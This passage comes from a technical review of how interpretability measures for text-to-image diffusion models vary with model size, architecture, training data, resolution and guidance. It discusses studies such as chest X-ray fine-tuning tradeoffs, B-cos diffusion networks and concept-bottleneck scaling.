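A single score for each model hides most of these choices. It's better to train many autoencoders and report how the results change with the settings. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) did something similar for language models, training 90 autoencoders at six levels of sparsity. For image generators, a fair comparison could work as follows:

1. Take several sizes of one model family that share their training data, text encoder and resolution.
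2. Add the same noise to the same photographs, and record each model's activity at several timesteps and at matching depths, such as a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through.
3. Center or whiten the activity in the same way for every model. Train autoencoders with several values of k and several dictionary sizes, including both equal sizes and equal multiples of width. Continue until more training data stops helping, and repeat each run with at least three random starts.
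4. For every autoencoder, report the explained variance, the share of dead features, and how much the picture changes when the reconstruction replaces the original activity.
5. Choose features at random, including rare ones, and test their names on new pictures, some of which don't activate them. Count dead features separately, and repeat the test on random-weight copies of the models.
6. Switch the same number of features on at several strengths, and measure both the intended change and the side effects.

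Step 4 needs both measures of reconstruction because they can give conflicting results. Surkov and colleagues report both for two blocks of SDXL Turbo with 5,120 features. They measure picture change with LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look to people.

| Features kept (k) | Early block: explained variance | Early block: picture change | Late block: explained variance | Late block: picture change |
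|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67.8% | 0.304 | 57.2% | 0.197 |
| 10 | 73.7% | 0.258 | 64.2% | 0.162 |
| 20 | 78.8% | 0.219 | 70.6% | 0.130 |

The early block always has the higher explained variance, but replacing its activity damages the image more, probably because later blocks compound the early block's errors. Comparing two models by explained variance alone could mislead in the same way.

In the table, the late block needs between 10 and 20 features to explain as much variance as the early block does with 5. This comparison is easier to interpret than a difference of about 10 points at one value of k, because it shows how many more features someone would have to read to explain the same share of the activity. The whole curve also matters because, if two models' curves cross, either model could look better depending on the value of k.

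For step 6, He and colleagues propose dividing the average change in the intended attribute by the average change in all other attributes, as measured by classifiers. If switching on a "smile" feature changes the smile score by 2 and the other scores by an average of 0.5, the ratio is 4. A barely visible edit can also have a high ratio, so the size of the intended change should be reported alongside it.

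Even with all these controls, the two readings of version (c) can give different answers. If a larger model needs 40 active features where a smaller one needs 20, and each feature is just as easy to name, fully explaining a picture takes more work but interpreting a single feature does not.

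## Whether interpretability costs image quality at a fixed size

Researchers test version (d) of the claim, the tradeoff at a fixed size, by changing a model's design or training and measuring both quality and interpretability. The clearest tradeoff found this way appeared with chest X-rays, but the same change in training improved both scores on everyday photographs.

### A tradeoff in chest X-rays

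Dombrowski, Reynaud and colleagues (2023), in *Trade-offs in Fine-tuned Diffusion Models Between Accuracy and Interpretability*, further trained Stable Diffusion 2 on about 163,000 chest X-rays paired with short summaries from radiologists' reports. They made one version by training the text encoder along with the U-Net, as earlier work recommended, and another by freezing the text encoder so that only the U-Net changed. Both versions have the same architecture and number of parameters.

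They measured quality with FID on 5,000 generated images, using the usual Inception features and then features from a network trained on chest X-rays. For interpretability, they took the attention map for the name of a disease, averaged over all layers and several timesteps, and compared it with a box marking the disease in a real X-ray. They used three scores:

- AUC is the chance that a random point inside the box gets more attention than a random point outside it. Guessing gives 50%.
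- Top-1 accuracy is how often the point with the most attention falls inside the box.
- The contrast-to-noise ratio is (μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the attention inside and outside the box. It is zero when attention is no stronger inside.

| | Original model | Text encoder trained | Text encoder frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 237.6 | 61.9 | 75.5 |
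| FID with X-ray features | 104.9 | 7.7 | 10.1 |
| AUC | 60.6% | 54% | 79% |
| Top-1 accuracy | 5.7% | 10% | 45% |
| Contrast-to-noise ratio | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.92 |

Training the text encoder improved FID by 13.6 points, but the resulting disease maps were close to chance. Of the eight diseases, the trained-encoder version located only pneumothorax (air around the lung) better than the frozen one did, and pneumothorax makes up 245 of the 1,162 test cases. Without those cases, the trained version's AUC falls to about 47%, slightly worse than guessing, while the frozen version's rises to about 81%.

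It is less clear whether freezing the encoder lowered image quality overall. Freezing it made the generated X-rays less realistic by FID, but a diagnostic classifier recognized the requested disease about equally well in both versions (an AUC of 77.3% with the trained encoder and 77.1% with the frozen one). The frozen version did better on six of the eight diseases, and its images were at least as varied.

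The trained-encoder version also trained for longer, running for 60,000 steps (about 94 passes through the training set). The frozen version ran for 30,000 steps (about 47 passes) because it worked better when stopped there. The extra training of the encoder on so few reports may have caused some of the damage.

Dombrowski and colleagues also trained both versions on plain disease names and on summaries written by ChatGPT. The frozen version had the higher contrast-to-noise ratio with all three kinds of text, so the kind of text doesn't explain the gap. Its ratio was 0.95 against 0.15 with the real summaries, 0.42 against 0.22 with ChatGPT's, and 0.80 against 0.29 with the disease names alone.

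### No tradeoff in photographs

The researchers repeated the comparison on COCO photographs, using the attention map for an object's name to locate the object.

| | Training steps | FID | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 26.1 | 91.8% |
| Text encoder trained | 10,000 | 29.5 | 79.0% |
| Text encoder trained | 150,000 | 25.0 | 90.1% |
| Text encoder frozen | 10,000 | 25.8 | 91.3% |
| Text encoder frozen | 150,000 | 19.4 | 91.5% |

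Here the frozen version is better on both measures after either amount of training. When the encoder was trained, both scores at first became worse than the original model's, then recovered together.

One likely reason for the difference is that the text encoder had already been trained on a huge number of ordinary captions, so further training could add little. It had been trained on far less radiology text, and its vocabulary doesn't include "cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart), which it splits into four tokens. Training the encoder could therefore improve the X-rays a great deal while also disrupting the link between words and regions. Too little training is an unlikely explanation, because the X-ray version was trained on over six times as many examples as the longest COCO run and still didn't recover.

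Even for X-rays, the tradeoff may not hold at the frontier. In an appendix, Dombrowski and colleagues describe a frozen-encoder model trained only on X-rays taken from back to front. It beat the trained-encoder version on both FID (48.0) and AUC (76.9%). Its top-1 accuracy was 32.5%, lower than the other frozen model's, but the test included X-rays taken from front to back, which it was not trained on.

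The standard recipe was therefore not on the quality-interpretability frontier, so a comparison with it can't show whether models on the frontier trade one for the other. The missing experiment is to test a trained encoder on the same restricted set of X-rays. If FID were well below 48 and the disease maps were still poor, the evidence for version (d) would be much stronger.

The trained-encoder version still had an AUC of only 52.1% after 10,000 extra steps with the encoder frozen. A lab that wants usable attention maps may therefore have to freeze the encoder from the start of fine-tuning.

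### Does locating a disease count as interpretability?

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the trained-encoder models have completely lost their interpretability and have "no semantic understanding" of the prompt, but one of their results suggests that this is too strong. In the trained-encoder version, the token that marks the end of the prompt located the disease with a contrast-to-noise ratio of 0.68, nearly as high as its 0.72 in the frozen version.

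The text encoder processes the prompt from left to right, so the end token's vector can contain information from the entire prompt. When the encoder is trained too, training can apparently move the useful information to the end token and leave little in the disease words. The network's attention still highlights the diseased region, but an investigator who looks only at the attention for the word "effusion" won't find it.

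However, if a report mentions an effusion on the left and pneumonia on the right, the end token may highlight both without showing which word goes with which region. Word-to-region attribution therefore got worse, as in version (b). The experiment provides no evidence about version (c), because it didn't test whether the model's units or features became harder to understand.

A high localization score can also be misleading. Diseases tend to appear in typical places, so a map that always highlights the lungs could score fairly well without responding to the patient. Before any fine-tuning on X-rays, Stable Diffusion 2 already had an AUC of 80% for edema (fluid in the lungs). A good control would be the average box for each disease in other patients. Like other attention scores, localization scores also can't be used to show that a word caused anything in a generated picture.

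Still, unlike most interpretability scores, the measure uses boxes that radiologists checked, and its result is useful in itself. The frozen version's ratio of 0.92 is comparable to the scores of three systems designed to link phrases to regions of X-rays, which range from 0.82 to 1.14. It would be more accurate to call the measure attention localization, and to say that the standard recipe improved FID but worsened localization.

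### B-cos diffusion models

Other researchers have built interpretability into the generator itself. Bernold, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks*, replaced the units of Stable Diffusion 2.1's U-Net with a kind that makes each word's contribution traceable. An ordinary unit multiplies its input x by weights w and adds a constant. A B-cos unit has no constant, and computes

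|cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1) × ŵᵀx

where ŵ is the weight vector scaled to length one and B is a number above 1. If B = 2 and the input is at 60 degrees to the weights, the cosine is 0.5, so the output is half of what it would otherwise be. An input that points the same way as the weights loses nothing. Training therefore favors weights that resemble the patterns they respond to.

Because the units add no constants, the whole network reduces, for any one input, to a single matrix:

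output = W(x)x

The matrix changes with the input, but for a given picture it divides the output into a contribution from each word. A word's relevance score is the absolute value of its total contribution, divided by the sum of these absolute values for all words. Because the score adds up a word's effects across the picture before taking the absolute value, a word that brightens half the picture and darkens the other half equally would score zero.

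This matrix would miss many parts of a diffusion model, so the researchers removed them. They dropped the autoencoder and worked directly on 64×64-pixel images. They replaced the text encoder's output, which mixes words together, with the raw vector for each token, and masked the start, end and padding tokens. Most importantly, they had the network predict the clean image instead of the noise.

The training set contained 100,000 captioned pictures of bananas, cats, goats, flamingos and penguins. In one example, the sum of the contributions was very close to the generated picture, with a mean squared error of 0.0045. The word "flamingo" had an average relevance of 27.8%, compared with 3.0% for "a". When the prompt included "shark" but the model didn't draw one, the word had a relevance of only 0.18%.

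The paper acknowledges that the design currently reduces image quality, and results from its variants suggest why. A B-cos model that estimated the noise made clearly better pictures, but its explanations were much worse. The contributions added up to something like noise, and even after the researchers corrected for the starting noise, the explanation showed a penguin's orange beak as bright blue. Padding tokens accounted for about 45% of the computation.

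In a poster on the same work, Bernold and colleagues report that B-cos networks can produce results similar to an ordinary model's, and that leaving out the text encoder improves FID slightly. Most of the loss in quality therefore seems to come from estimating the clean picture. The researchers also tried shifting the noise into a range that suits the explanations, but the pictures got worse.

Of these image experiments, this one matches version (d) most closely, because changing what the network estimates improved the pictures and spoiled the explanations while the network stayed the same size. But the experiment was small, using one consumer graphics card and three pictures per training step. A better way to train models that estimate clean pictures might remove the tradeoff.

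### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck is a layer in which some of the activity must represent concepts that people have chosen, such as "smiling" or an artistic style. *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models* (Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) puts such a layer in the middle of image generators and adds two losses to the usual one. The concept loss penalizes the layer when its concept values don't match the labels, and the orthogonality loss discourages the rest of the layer from repeating the same information.

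They report no loss of image quality. Their examples include faces at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels from a generative adversarial network and images at 256 by 256 pixels from a diffusion model. Changing a concept's value in the layer changes the picture accordingly.

If the bottleneck doesn't reduce image quality, that may be because it leaves much of the picture unexplained. Part of the layer has no labels and can carry whatever the chosen concepts leave out. A generator with one labeled concept and a large unlabeled part could make excellent pictures even if that concept explained almost nothing about them. To test version (d), researchers would have to shrink the unlabeled part step by step and measure how quality changes. Labeling also takes effort, although later methods add a bottleneck to a finished generator with little or no labeling.

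### Does the price grow with scale?

Even if interpretability lowers image quality at each model size, larger models could still be more interpretable, as in the invented example of a small and a large model with and without a constraint. The important question is then whether the loss in quality grows with model size. None of these image experiments varied the size of a constrained model, so the evidence on this question comes from language models.

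The largest study is Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They work at Guide Labs, a company that builds such models. They put a concept bottleneck between a language model's last layer and its output, with over 33,000 labeled concepts, a larger number of unlabeled ones that the model learns for itself, and a leftover part. The score for each possible next word is then an exact sum:

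score = labeled concepts + unlabeled concepts + leftover

The researchers trained two types of language model, each with and without the bottleneck, across a roughly thousandfold range of training compute. For each of four compute budgets, they trained four to six sizes of model, giving the smaller ones more text so that the total compute stayed about the same. They then took the lowest loss at each budget and fitted a curve of the form

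loss = a × C^α

where C is compute and a more negative α means faster improvement. For ordinary next-word models, α was −0.060 without the bottleneck and −0.070 with it. For models that fill in masked words, it was −0.053 and −0.072.

Madsen and colleagues describe the increase in loss from the bottleneck as a small, fixed offset, but the exponents, taken literally, imply that it shrinks as compute grows. For next-word models, the ratio of the loss with the bottleneck to the loss without it is multiplied by 1000^−0.010, or about 0.93, over a thousandfold increase in compute. If the bottleneck raised the loss by 10% at the start (an invented figure), it would raise it by only about 3% at the end.

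The researchers point out that some of this improvement is an artifact. The list of concepts stays the same length while the model grows, so the bottleneck takes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of one with 8 billion. This puts the smallest models at an unusual disadvantage and makes the curve steeper. A fair reading is that the loss in image quality didn't grow over this range.

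### What the interpretability scores measure

Madsen and colleagues report that four interpretability scores also improved with compute, for both types of model:

- how accurately the model detects labeled concepts in new text;
- how little the labeled and unlabeled parts overlap;
- how much of each word's score comes from concepts instead of the leftover part;
- how well the words that a concept promotes match its label, as rated from 1 to 5 by another language model.

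The company chose these scores, and the first three closely match losses that the models trained on, so it isn't surprising that larger models do better on them. The fourth score is more informative because the models weren't directly trained to improve it. But it improved mainly with the amount of training text, and for next-word models the number of parameters made almost no difference. The result therefore supports the idea that more training data makes concepts clearer, but it is only weak evidence about the effect of model size.

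The third score also counts unlabeled concepts as explained. Suppose the labeled concepts contribute 6 to a word's score, the unlabeled ones 1 and the leftover part 1. The concepts' share is 7/8, or 0.875. The share would be the same if the labeled concepts contributed 1 and the unlabeled ones 6, although a person would understand far less. The company's 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, scored 0.876.

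All four scores require a model with a bottleneck, so the study can't show whether ordinary language models become harder to interpret as they grow.

Another result suggests a tradeoff at a fixed size. The researchers could have raised the third score to a perfect 1.0 by removing the leftover part, but doing so reduced the model's capability so much that they kept that part.

Training Steerling-8B exposed problems that small tests had missed. In the last third of the main run, the labeled and unlabeled parts began to overlap much more. Late in the run, switching on a concept often failed to steer the text, and about a third of concepts, mostly rare ones, never became active at any strength. When steering did work, the text was worse, with a quality rating of 0.97 out of 2, compared with 1.59 when the researchers named the concept in the prompt instead. They added a shorter second stage of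 training to address these problems. A model can therefore have good concept scores while its concepts give poor control over what it writes.

On standard tests, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. That is a respectable result for a constrained model, but those models also differ in data and design, so the gap doesn't measure how much the bottleneck lowers performance.

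### Sparse language models

Wider versions of Gao and colleagues' sparse transformers were both more capable and more interpretable, a second case in which the frontier moved with size.

Unlike the Guide Labs scores, this evidence allows a direct comparison with ordinary models, because researchers can measure circuit size in those too. However, sparsity raises the compute needed for a given capability at least a hundredfold, while Guide Labs' bottleneck adds only a few percent to the parameters of a large model. But sparsity makes a model's internal computation easier to analyze, while the bottleneck makes only the last step before the output interpretable and leaves the earlier layers as opaque as before.

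### From text to images

These results might not hold for image generators, partly because a language model's output is already made of words. Guide Labs could check a concept by listing the words it promotes and comparing them with the concept's label. An image generator's output at each timestep is usually an estimate of noise, and a list of the pixels that a concept changes would mean little to anyone.

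The exact sum also covers only one run of the network. In an image generator, a concept that shifts the layout in the first few rounds affects every later round, so adding up its direct contributions would miss much of its influence. The masked-word models in the Guide Labs study are also called diffusion models, but they fill in missing words instead of removing noise from a picture, so results from them don't settle how well the sum would work for image generators.

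Labeling is another difficulty. Guide Labs automatically labeled over a trillion tokens of text, passage by passage. Image concepts would need labels for regions as well as whole pictures, and much of what makes a picture look real, such as how light falls across fur, has no obvious name. If better pictures depend increasingly on such details, the unlabeled part of a bottleneck would have to encode more of the picture as quality improved. The loss in quality from explaining everything in words could then grow for images even if it stayed constant for text.

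## Separating model size from architecture, training data and resolution

None of the constrained image generators came in several sizes, so most of the evidence about size comes from comparing released models, which differ in much more than size. The table lists the six that researchers usually compare, ordered by the size of the image network, smallest first.

| | PixArt-Sigma | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | SDXL | Flux.1 [dev] |
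|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image network (parameters) | 0.6 billion | 0.86 billion | 0.87 billion | 2 billion | 2.6 billion | 12 billion |
| Text encoder | T5 | CLIP | OpenCLIP | two CLIP models and T5 | CLIP and OpenCLIP | T5, plus a CLIP summary vector |
| Attention to words | cross | cross | cross | joint | cross | joint |
| Training pictures | 33 million, high resolution | about 2 billion from the web | web pictures | filtered for looks and duplicates | internal set | undisclosed |
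| Captions | 60% machine-written | web text | web text | 50% machine-written | undisclosed | undisclosed |
| Usual picture size (pixels) | 1,024 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Latent grid | 128 × 128 × 4 | 64 × 64 × 4 | 96 × 96 × 4 | 128 × 128 × 16 | 128 × 128 × 4 | 128 × 128 × 16 |
| Attention grids | 64 × 64 | 64 × 64 down to 8 × 8 | 96 × 96 down to 12 × 12 | 64 × 64 | 64 × 64 and 32 × 32 | 64 × 64 |
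| Training objective | noise | noise | velocity | rectified flow | noise | rectified flow |
| Later changes | none | none | none | preference tuning | none | guidance distillation |

Most of these details come from Podell et al., Chen et al., Esser et al. and Greenberg. "Velocity" is a mixture of the noise and the clean picture, which the network estimates instead of the noise alone.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux differ in nearly every row of the table. PixArt-Sigma is an exception to the pattern because it has the smallest image network but shares its type of text encoder, machine-written captions and picture size with much larger models. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 are almost the same size but differ in several other rows.

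### Attention type

Joint attention can lower an attribution score because the attention weights are split between the words and the image positions. It could also raise the score, because the text positions pick up information about the picture as it forms, which might help the vector for "cat" match the cat that appears.

If joint attention caused a drop in scores, even a small joint-attention model would score lower than models of the other design. If size caused the drop, scores would fall within each design as models grew.

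Training both designs at the same size on the same pictures controls for model size and training data. Esser and colleagues compared four designs this way, including a cross-attention transformer and their own joint-attention one, but measured only validation loss, CLIPScore and FID. Scoring word maps from the same models would show how attention type affects attribution.

### Text encoders

A text encoder can split one word into several tokens, and the investigator must then combine their maps. *RegionRoute* (2026), a method for changing the style of one region of a picture, averages the maps of all the tokens in a style phrase. Meng and colleagues average over the words of names such as "potted plants". In an invented example, one encoder keeps "flamingo" whole, with a weight of 0.30 on the bird, and another splits it into three tokens with weights of 0.03, 0.03 and 0.30. The second encoder's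 average is only 0.12, although its third token is as informative as the whole word. This problem would mostly affect long and rare words, so a researcher can check for it by repeating the test with words that every encoder keeps whole.

The encoder can also move the meaning of one word into the vectors of others, which is harder to detect. Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) studied this in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* by training small cross-attention transformers to draw two shapes from prompts such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". They varied the network's size and the text encoder. One encoder was T5, which mixes information between words. Another gave each token a fixed random vector and its position in the prompt, so no word's vector contained information about other words.

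The table shows how often the two shapes were in the right arrangement, with and without an extra "the" before the second shape's name. The larger network has twice as many layers as the smaller one, and each layer is twice as wide.

| Text encoder and network | Ordinary prompt | Extra "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors, smaller network | 83% | 83% |
| Random vectors, larger network | 84% | 86% |
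| T5, smaller network | 81% | 49% |
| T5, larger network | 81% | 50% |

Size made almost no difference here, while the encoder determined whether one harmless word would break the model.

The encoder also changed how the network worked internally. With random vectors, a single attention head attended to the relation word and marked where the first shape should go. Cutting that head's attention to relation words lowered accuracy on arrangements from 67% to 33%. With T5, hiding the relation word from the network had very little effect, but hiding the second shape word reduced accuracy by 50% on shapes, on arrangements and on giving each shape its own color. The vector for the second shape word, such as "circle", apparently also encoded the relation, such as "above".

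An attribution test that hides "above" and measures the resulting change would therefore give the T5 model a score near zero, even though the model follows the word. An investigator could still find the information in the shape word's vector. When Wang and colleagues removed the direction for one arrangement from that vector and added the direction for another, the shapes moved accordingly.

When a text encoder mixes information between words, it can lower the scores of relation words and adjectives and raise those of nouns. A researcher can detect this by hiding each token in turn and checking whether one word's influence has moved to another. Using the same encoder for every model size removes the confound. Comparing only models that use CLIP isn't enough, because Wang and colleagues found that CLIP moves information about relations into the shape words much as T5 does.

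### Training pictures and captions

Esser and colleagues removed near-duplicates and pictures with low predicted aesthetic ratings. Chen and colleagues kept only pictures above roughly 1,000 pixels, most of them attractive and many in artistic styles. A model trained on such pictures may produce large, clear objects that are easy to outline, which would raise its attribution score on its own pictures. It may do worse on ordinary photographs, as Stable Diffusion 3 Medium did when matching captions.

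If differences in training data distort the comparison, the ranking of the models changes with the test pictures. Testing every model on the same photographs and on the pictures generated by every other model would reveal this problem, but only training the models on the same data removes it.

Machine-written captions can also make words easier to trace, because they describe more of the picture. In Esser and colleagues' test at a fixed model size, replacing half the captions with machine-written ones raised the GenEval score for placing objects correctly from 6.5% to 18.0%, and for giving each object the right color from 11.8% to 24.8%. The score for single objects fell slightly, from 95.0% to 93.8%. The largest gains were on prompts that require connecting particular words to particular objects. If attribution improved in the same way, someone comparing released models might credit the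 improvement to size.

Recaptioning may have the opposite effect on rare words. In Chen and colleagues' set of 33 million pictures, the machine-written captions averaged 54 nouns and the originals 14, but the number of different nouns that appeared more than ten times fell from 294,000 to 77,000. A model trained mainly on the new captions might have a very clear feature for "dog" and none for an unusual breed. Researchers should report scores for common and rare words separately. They should also test both short and long prompts, because the machine-written captions averaged 180 words and a prompt as short as "a cat on grass" is unusual input for a model trained on them.

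SDXL has another input that word maps cannot show. During training, this input gives the original size of each picture. Podell and colleagues added it so that the network could learn from small pictures without producing blurry output. They tested the idea on three ImageNet generators. Discarding pictures below 512 pixels left only 70,000 and gave an FID of 43.84. Keeping all the pictures improved the FID to 39.76, and adding the size input improved it to 36.53.

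In SDXL, setting a larger "original size" makes the picture look better, so its sharpness depends partly on a setting that the user may never see. Investigators should keep this setting fixed, or they may attribute its effects to the prompt.

### The size of the attention cells

An attention map can only be as precise as its grid. When SDXL generates a 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image, its 32 × 32 maps have cells 32 pixels wide and its 64 × 64 maps have cells 16 pixels wide. Suppose the image contains a square object 72 pixels wide, with its top left corner on a corner of the grid. A perfect map marks every cell the object touches.

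With 32-pixel cells, the map needs three cells in each direction and marks a square 96 pixels wide. The object lies entirely inside this square, so the intersection over union (IoU) is

72² / 96² = 5,184 / 9,216 = 0.56.

With 16-pixel cells, the map needs five in each direction and marks a square 80 pixels wide:

72² / 80² = 5,184 / 6,400 = 0.81.

The score rises by 25 points out of 100, even though the model represents the object no better. If the object is placed at random instead, it often touches an extra row or column of cells, and the averages fall to about 0.49 and 0.68.

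The gap depends on how the investigator treats cells that the object only partly fills, and on the object's size. If she marks only the cells completely inside the object, both grids give a square 64 pixels wide and an IoU of 0.79. For a square object 720 pixels wide, marking every cell it touches gives an IoU of 0.96 with the coarse grid and 1.00 with the fine one.

If cell size explains why one model beats another, the difference should be large for small objects and nearly absent for big ones. The error can favor either the smaller or the larger model. For example, averaging every layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5 favors the larger model, Flux, because it mixes in maps of 8 × 8 cells, each 64 pixels wide in a 512-pixel-wide picture, while all of Flux's maps are 64 × 64.

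Reading only the finest layer is a poor solution because that layer may contain less information about objects. Meng and colleagues report scores for how well activations in Stable Diffusion 1.5 separate objects. A 32 × 32 layer scored 53.6, while a 64 × 64 layer scored only 31.6.

*RegionRoute* instead shrinks the true outline to the grid of the attention map. A comparison between models should put every map and outline on the coarsest grid that any of the models uses, because otherwise the model with the coarser grid has an easier task. Another option is to divide each model's score by the score a perfect map would get on that model's grid under the same rule. For example, if one model scores 0.45 out of a possible 0.56 and another scores 0.65 out of a possible 0.81 (invented scores), both reach 80% of their maximum.

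Training resolution also affects a model's score when the test pictures differ in size from its training pictures. The researcher should therefore run each model on test pictures at its training resolution, then resize the maps to the common grid.

### Noise levels and training objectives

Many interpretability scores depend on the timestep, but the same timestep can mean different things in two models. More pixels give the network more noisy observations of the same scene, so a given amount of noise hides less in a large picture than in a small one. Esser and colleagues estimate the correction by imagining a picture of a single flat color. If a picture's sides are r times as long, a timestep t for the smaller picture corresponds to

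t′ = rt / (1 + (r − 1)t)

for the larger one. With sides twice as long, t = 0.5 becomes 1/1.5, or about 0.67. Reading both models at 0.5 would show the larger picture at a later stage, with more of its content already settled. That could raise the score of a high-resolution model if the investigator wants clear object outlines, or lower it if she wants to see how the layout forms.

The formula is only a starting point, because real pictures are not one flat color. When the researchers asked people to compare pictures made at 1,024 pixels with different corrections, people preferred those with r above 1.5, and the researchers chose 3.

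Rectified flow models also use a different noise schedule from older models, so the same timestep can correspond to a different noise level. It's safer to match models by signal-to-noise ratio, correct for resolution, and then plot the interpretability score over the whole range. If one model's curve is just a shifted copy of the other's, the models are equally interpretable but reach the same scores at different noise levels.

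The training objective also affects image quality at a fixed size. Esser and colleagues compared 61 training formulas while keeping the architecture and data the same. Two versions of rectified flow differed only in which timesteps training sampled most often. On one dataset, the first had an FID of 89.7 and a CLIPScore of 0.219, while the second had a much worse FID, 147.7, but a better CLIPScore, 0.234. A study of quality and interpretability could reach opposite conclusions about this pair depending on which score it used.

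### Distillation, tuning and guidance

Distillation trains a fast model to imitate a slower one, usually of the same size. Chen and colleagues made a one-step version of their generator, which had an FID of 13.35, compared with 9.27 for the original running 20 steps. An attribution method that adds up maps over the timesteps would have 20 times as many maps for the original. That could make the combined maps less noisy, or blur them by including early steps in which the objects had no clear shape. Because the two versions have the same number of parameters, comparing them would measure the effect of distillation. A study of size should use only undistilled models.

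Preference tuning is less predictable. In Esser and colleagues' largest model, it raised the GenEval score for counting from 0.66 to 0.73 but lowered the score for position from 0.40 to 0.34. Tuning could therefore make the word "three" easier to trace and the word "left" harder to trace, without any change in size. Testing the models as they were before tuning avoids this problem.

A released system may also include a second network, such as SDXL's optional "refiner", which improves the details of a finished picture. When Podell and colleagues asked people to choose among four systems, SDXL with the refiner won 48% of the votes and SDXL alone 37%, with the rest going to the two older models. A researcher who inspects only the main network should measure image quality on pictures made without the refiner.

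Guidance strength can change quality more than size does. Meng and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 30,000 COCO captions at five strengths:

| Guidance strength | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 37.84 | 24.22 | 19.27 | 18.98 | 19.38 |
| CLIPScore | 29.84 | 30.78 | 31.34 | 31.53 | 31.60 |

Going from 2 to 7.5 halved the FID and raised CLIPScore by 1.7 points. Across Mei and colleagues' U-Nets, a 22-fold increase in size lowered FID by only 3.6 and raised CLIPScore by 0.4 on the same scale.

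In most models, the sampler applies guidance after the network has made its two estimates, so guidance changes the attention maps only indirectly, by steering the process toward a different picture. Flux is an exception because, as Greenberg describes, its network combines the guidance strength with the timestep and the summary of the prompt. The strength can therefore change Flux's internal activity even when the noisy picture is the same.

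Guidance can also change when the model settles what to draw. Handke, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models*, measured this from the network's own errors. At each noise level they estimate the probability γ that the picture belongs to one of two classes, and calculate the uncertainty

−γ log₂ γ − (1 − γ) log₂(1 − γ).

Uncertainty between two outcomes, measured as entropy in bits, is 1 when they are equally likely and about 0.29 when one has a probability of 95%. In an ImageNet generator, applying guidance throughout sampling made the uncertainty fall earlier, while the picture was still very noisy. A map from an early timestep could therefore look clearer in a strongly guided model only because the object was already largely determined.

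The best guidance strength varies with model size, so researchers should test several strengths and check whether the models rank in the same order at each.

### Failed pictures and successful ones

Some measures work better on models that follow their prompts well, so a model's failure to follow a prompt can be mistaken for poor interpretability. Handke and colleagues also used their method on Stable Diffusion 1.5, comparing "A wooden chair" with versions that add a detail, such as a cat or blue walls. The method is meant to show when the model adds that detail, but they warn that changing the prompt can alter the pictures more than intended, which makes a single detail hard to isolate. They suggest trying SDXL or Stable Diffusion 3 next. If these larger models gave cleaner results, the reason might be that they follow prompts better, even if their internals are no easier to understand.

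In Wang and colleagues' study, with random word vectors, the three larger networks had heads that read the relation word, and the smallest had none. The smallest network also got the arrangement right only 9% of the time. It had hardly any method to find, so the missing head is not a sign that its method is hidden.

Both examples make larger models look more interpretable than they are. Trying to correct this by scoring only the pictures that show what the prompt asked for introduces a selection effect in the other direction.

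In an invented example, suppose a test has 60 easy prompts and 40 hard ones. For both models, the attribution score is 80 when the model draws an easy prompt correctly, 50 when it draws a hard one correctly, and 20 when it fails. The small model succeeds on 54 easy prompts and 4 hard ones, while the large model succeeds on 57 easy prompts and 32 hard ones.

| Average attribution score | Small model | Large model |
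|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 53.6 | 63.8 |
| Successful pictures only | 77.9 | 69.2 |
| Successful pictures, weighted 60% easy and 40% hard | 68.0 | 68.0 |

The large model scores 10 points higher than the small one when every picture counts, but 9 points lower when only the successes count. The small model does well in the second comparison because nearly all its successes are easy. Neither difference measures how traceable a correctly drawn picture is.

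In the third row, easy and hard prompts have the same weight for both models, which removes the effect. This works here because all the hard prompts are equally hard. In a real test, the four hard prompts that the small model drew correctly would probably be the easiest of the forty, so the weighted score would still favor it somewhat. Comparing the models only on prompts that both draw correctly is fairer, but leaves almost no hard prompts. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by running every model on the same real photographs, although that tests how a model processes an existing picture rather than how it generates one.

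Selection also limits what we can learn from a single model. Wang and colleagues looked for similar heads in PixArt-Sigma, which could draw only 8 of 30 pairs of objects with more than trivial accuracy. They found a few heads linked to spatial arrangement, but we can infer little from this about the other 22 pairs. A stronger generator might reach that accuracy on 25 pairs, including many that are harder to trace.

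### Why regression cannot separate the causes

Six released models are too few to remove all these confounds by regressing the interpretability scores on size, attention type, resolution and so on. A regression with seven possible causes has eight numbers to estimate, including the intercept, so many different sets of estimates would fit the six scores perfectly.

Some causes could not be separated even if the scores were perfectly accurate. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and Flux are the only models in the table that use joint attention, rectified flow or 16-channel latent grids, and both use all three, so an apparent effect of one could equally be due to either of the others. Adding more released models would only partly solve this, because labs tend to adopt new methods together.

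Including fewer causes in the fit gives an answer, but the answer depends on which causes the researcher picks. Here are two ways to fit the Pascal VOC scores that Meng and colleagues got with their automatic procedure, each with three adjustable numbers.

| Model | Measured score | Fit from size and resolution | Fit from attention type and resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-Sigma | 63.6 | 63.1 | 64.6 |
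| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 60.7 | 60.7 | 60.7 |
| SDXL | 65.6 | 66.6 | 64.6 |
| Flux | 70.7 | 70.2 | 70.7 |

Both fits come within about a point of every score. In the first, each doubling of size adds 1.6 points, while in the second, size adds nothing and joint attention adds 6.1 points. The effect attributed to resolution could also come from any other difference between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the three newer models, such as better training data.

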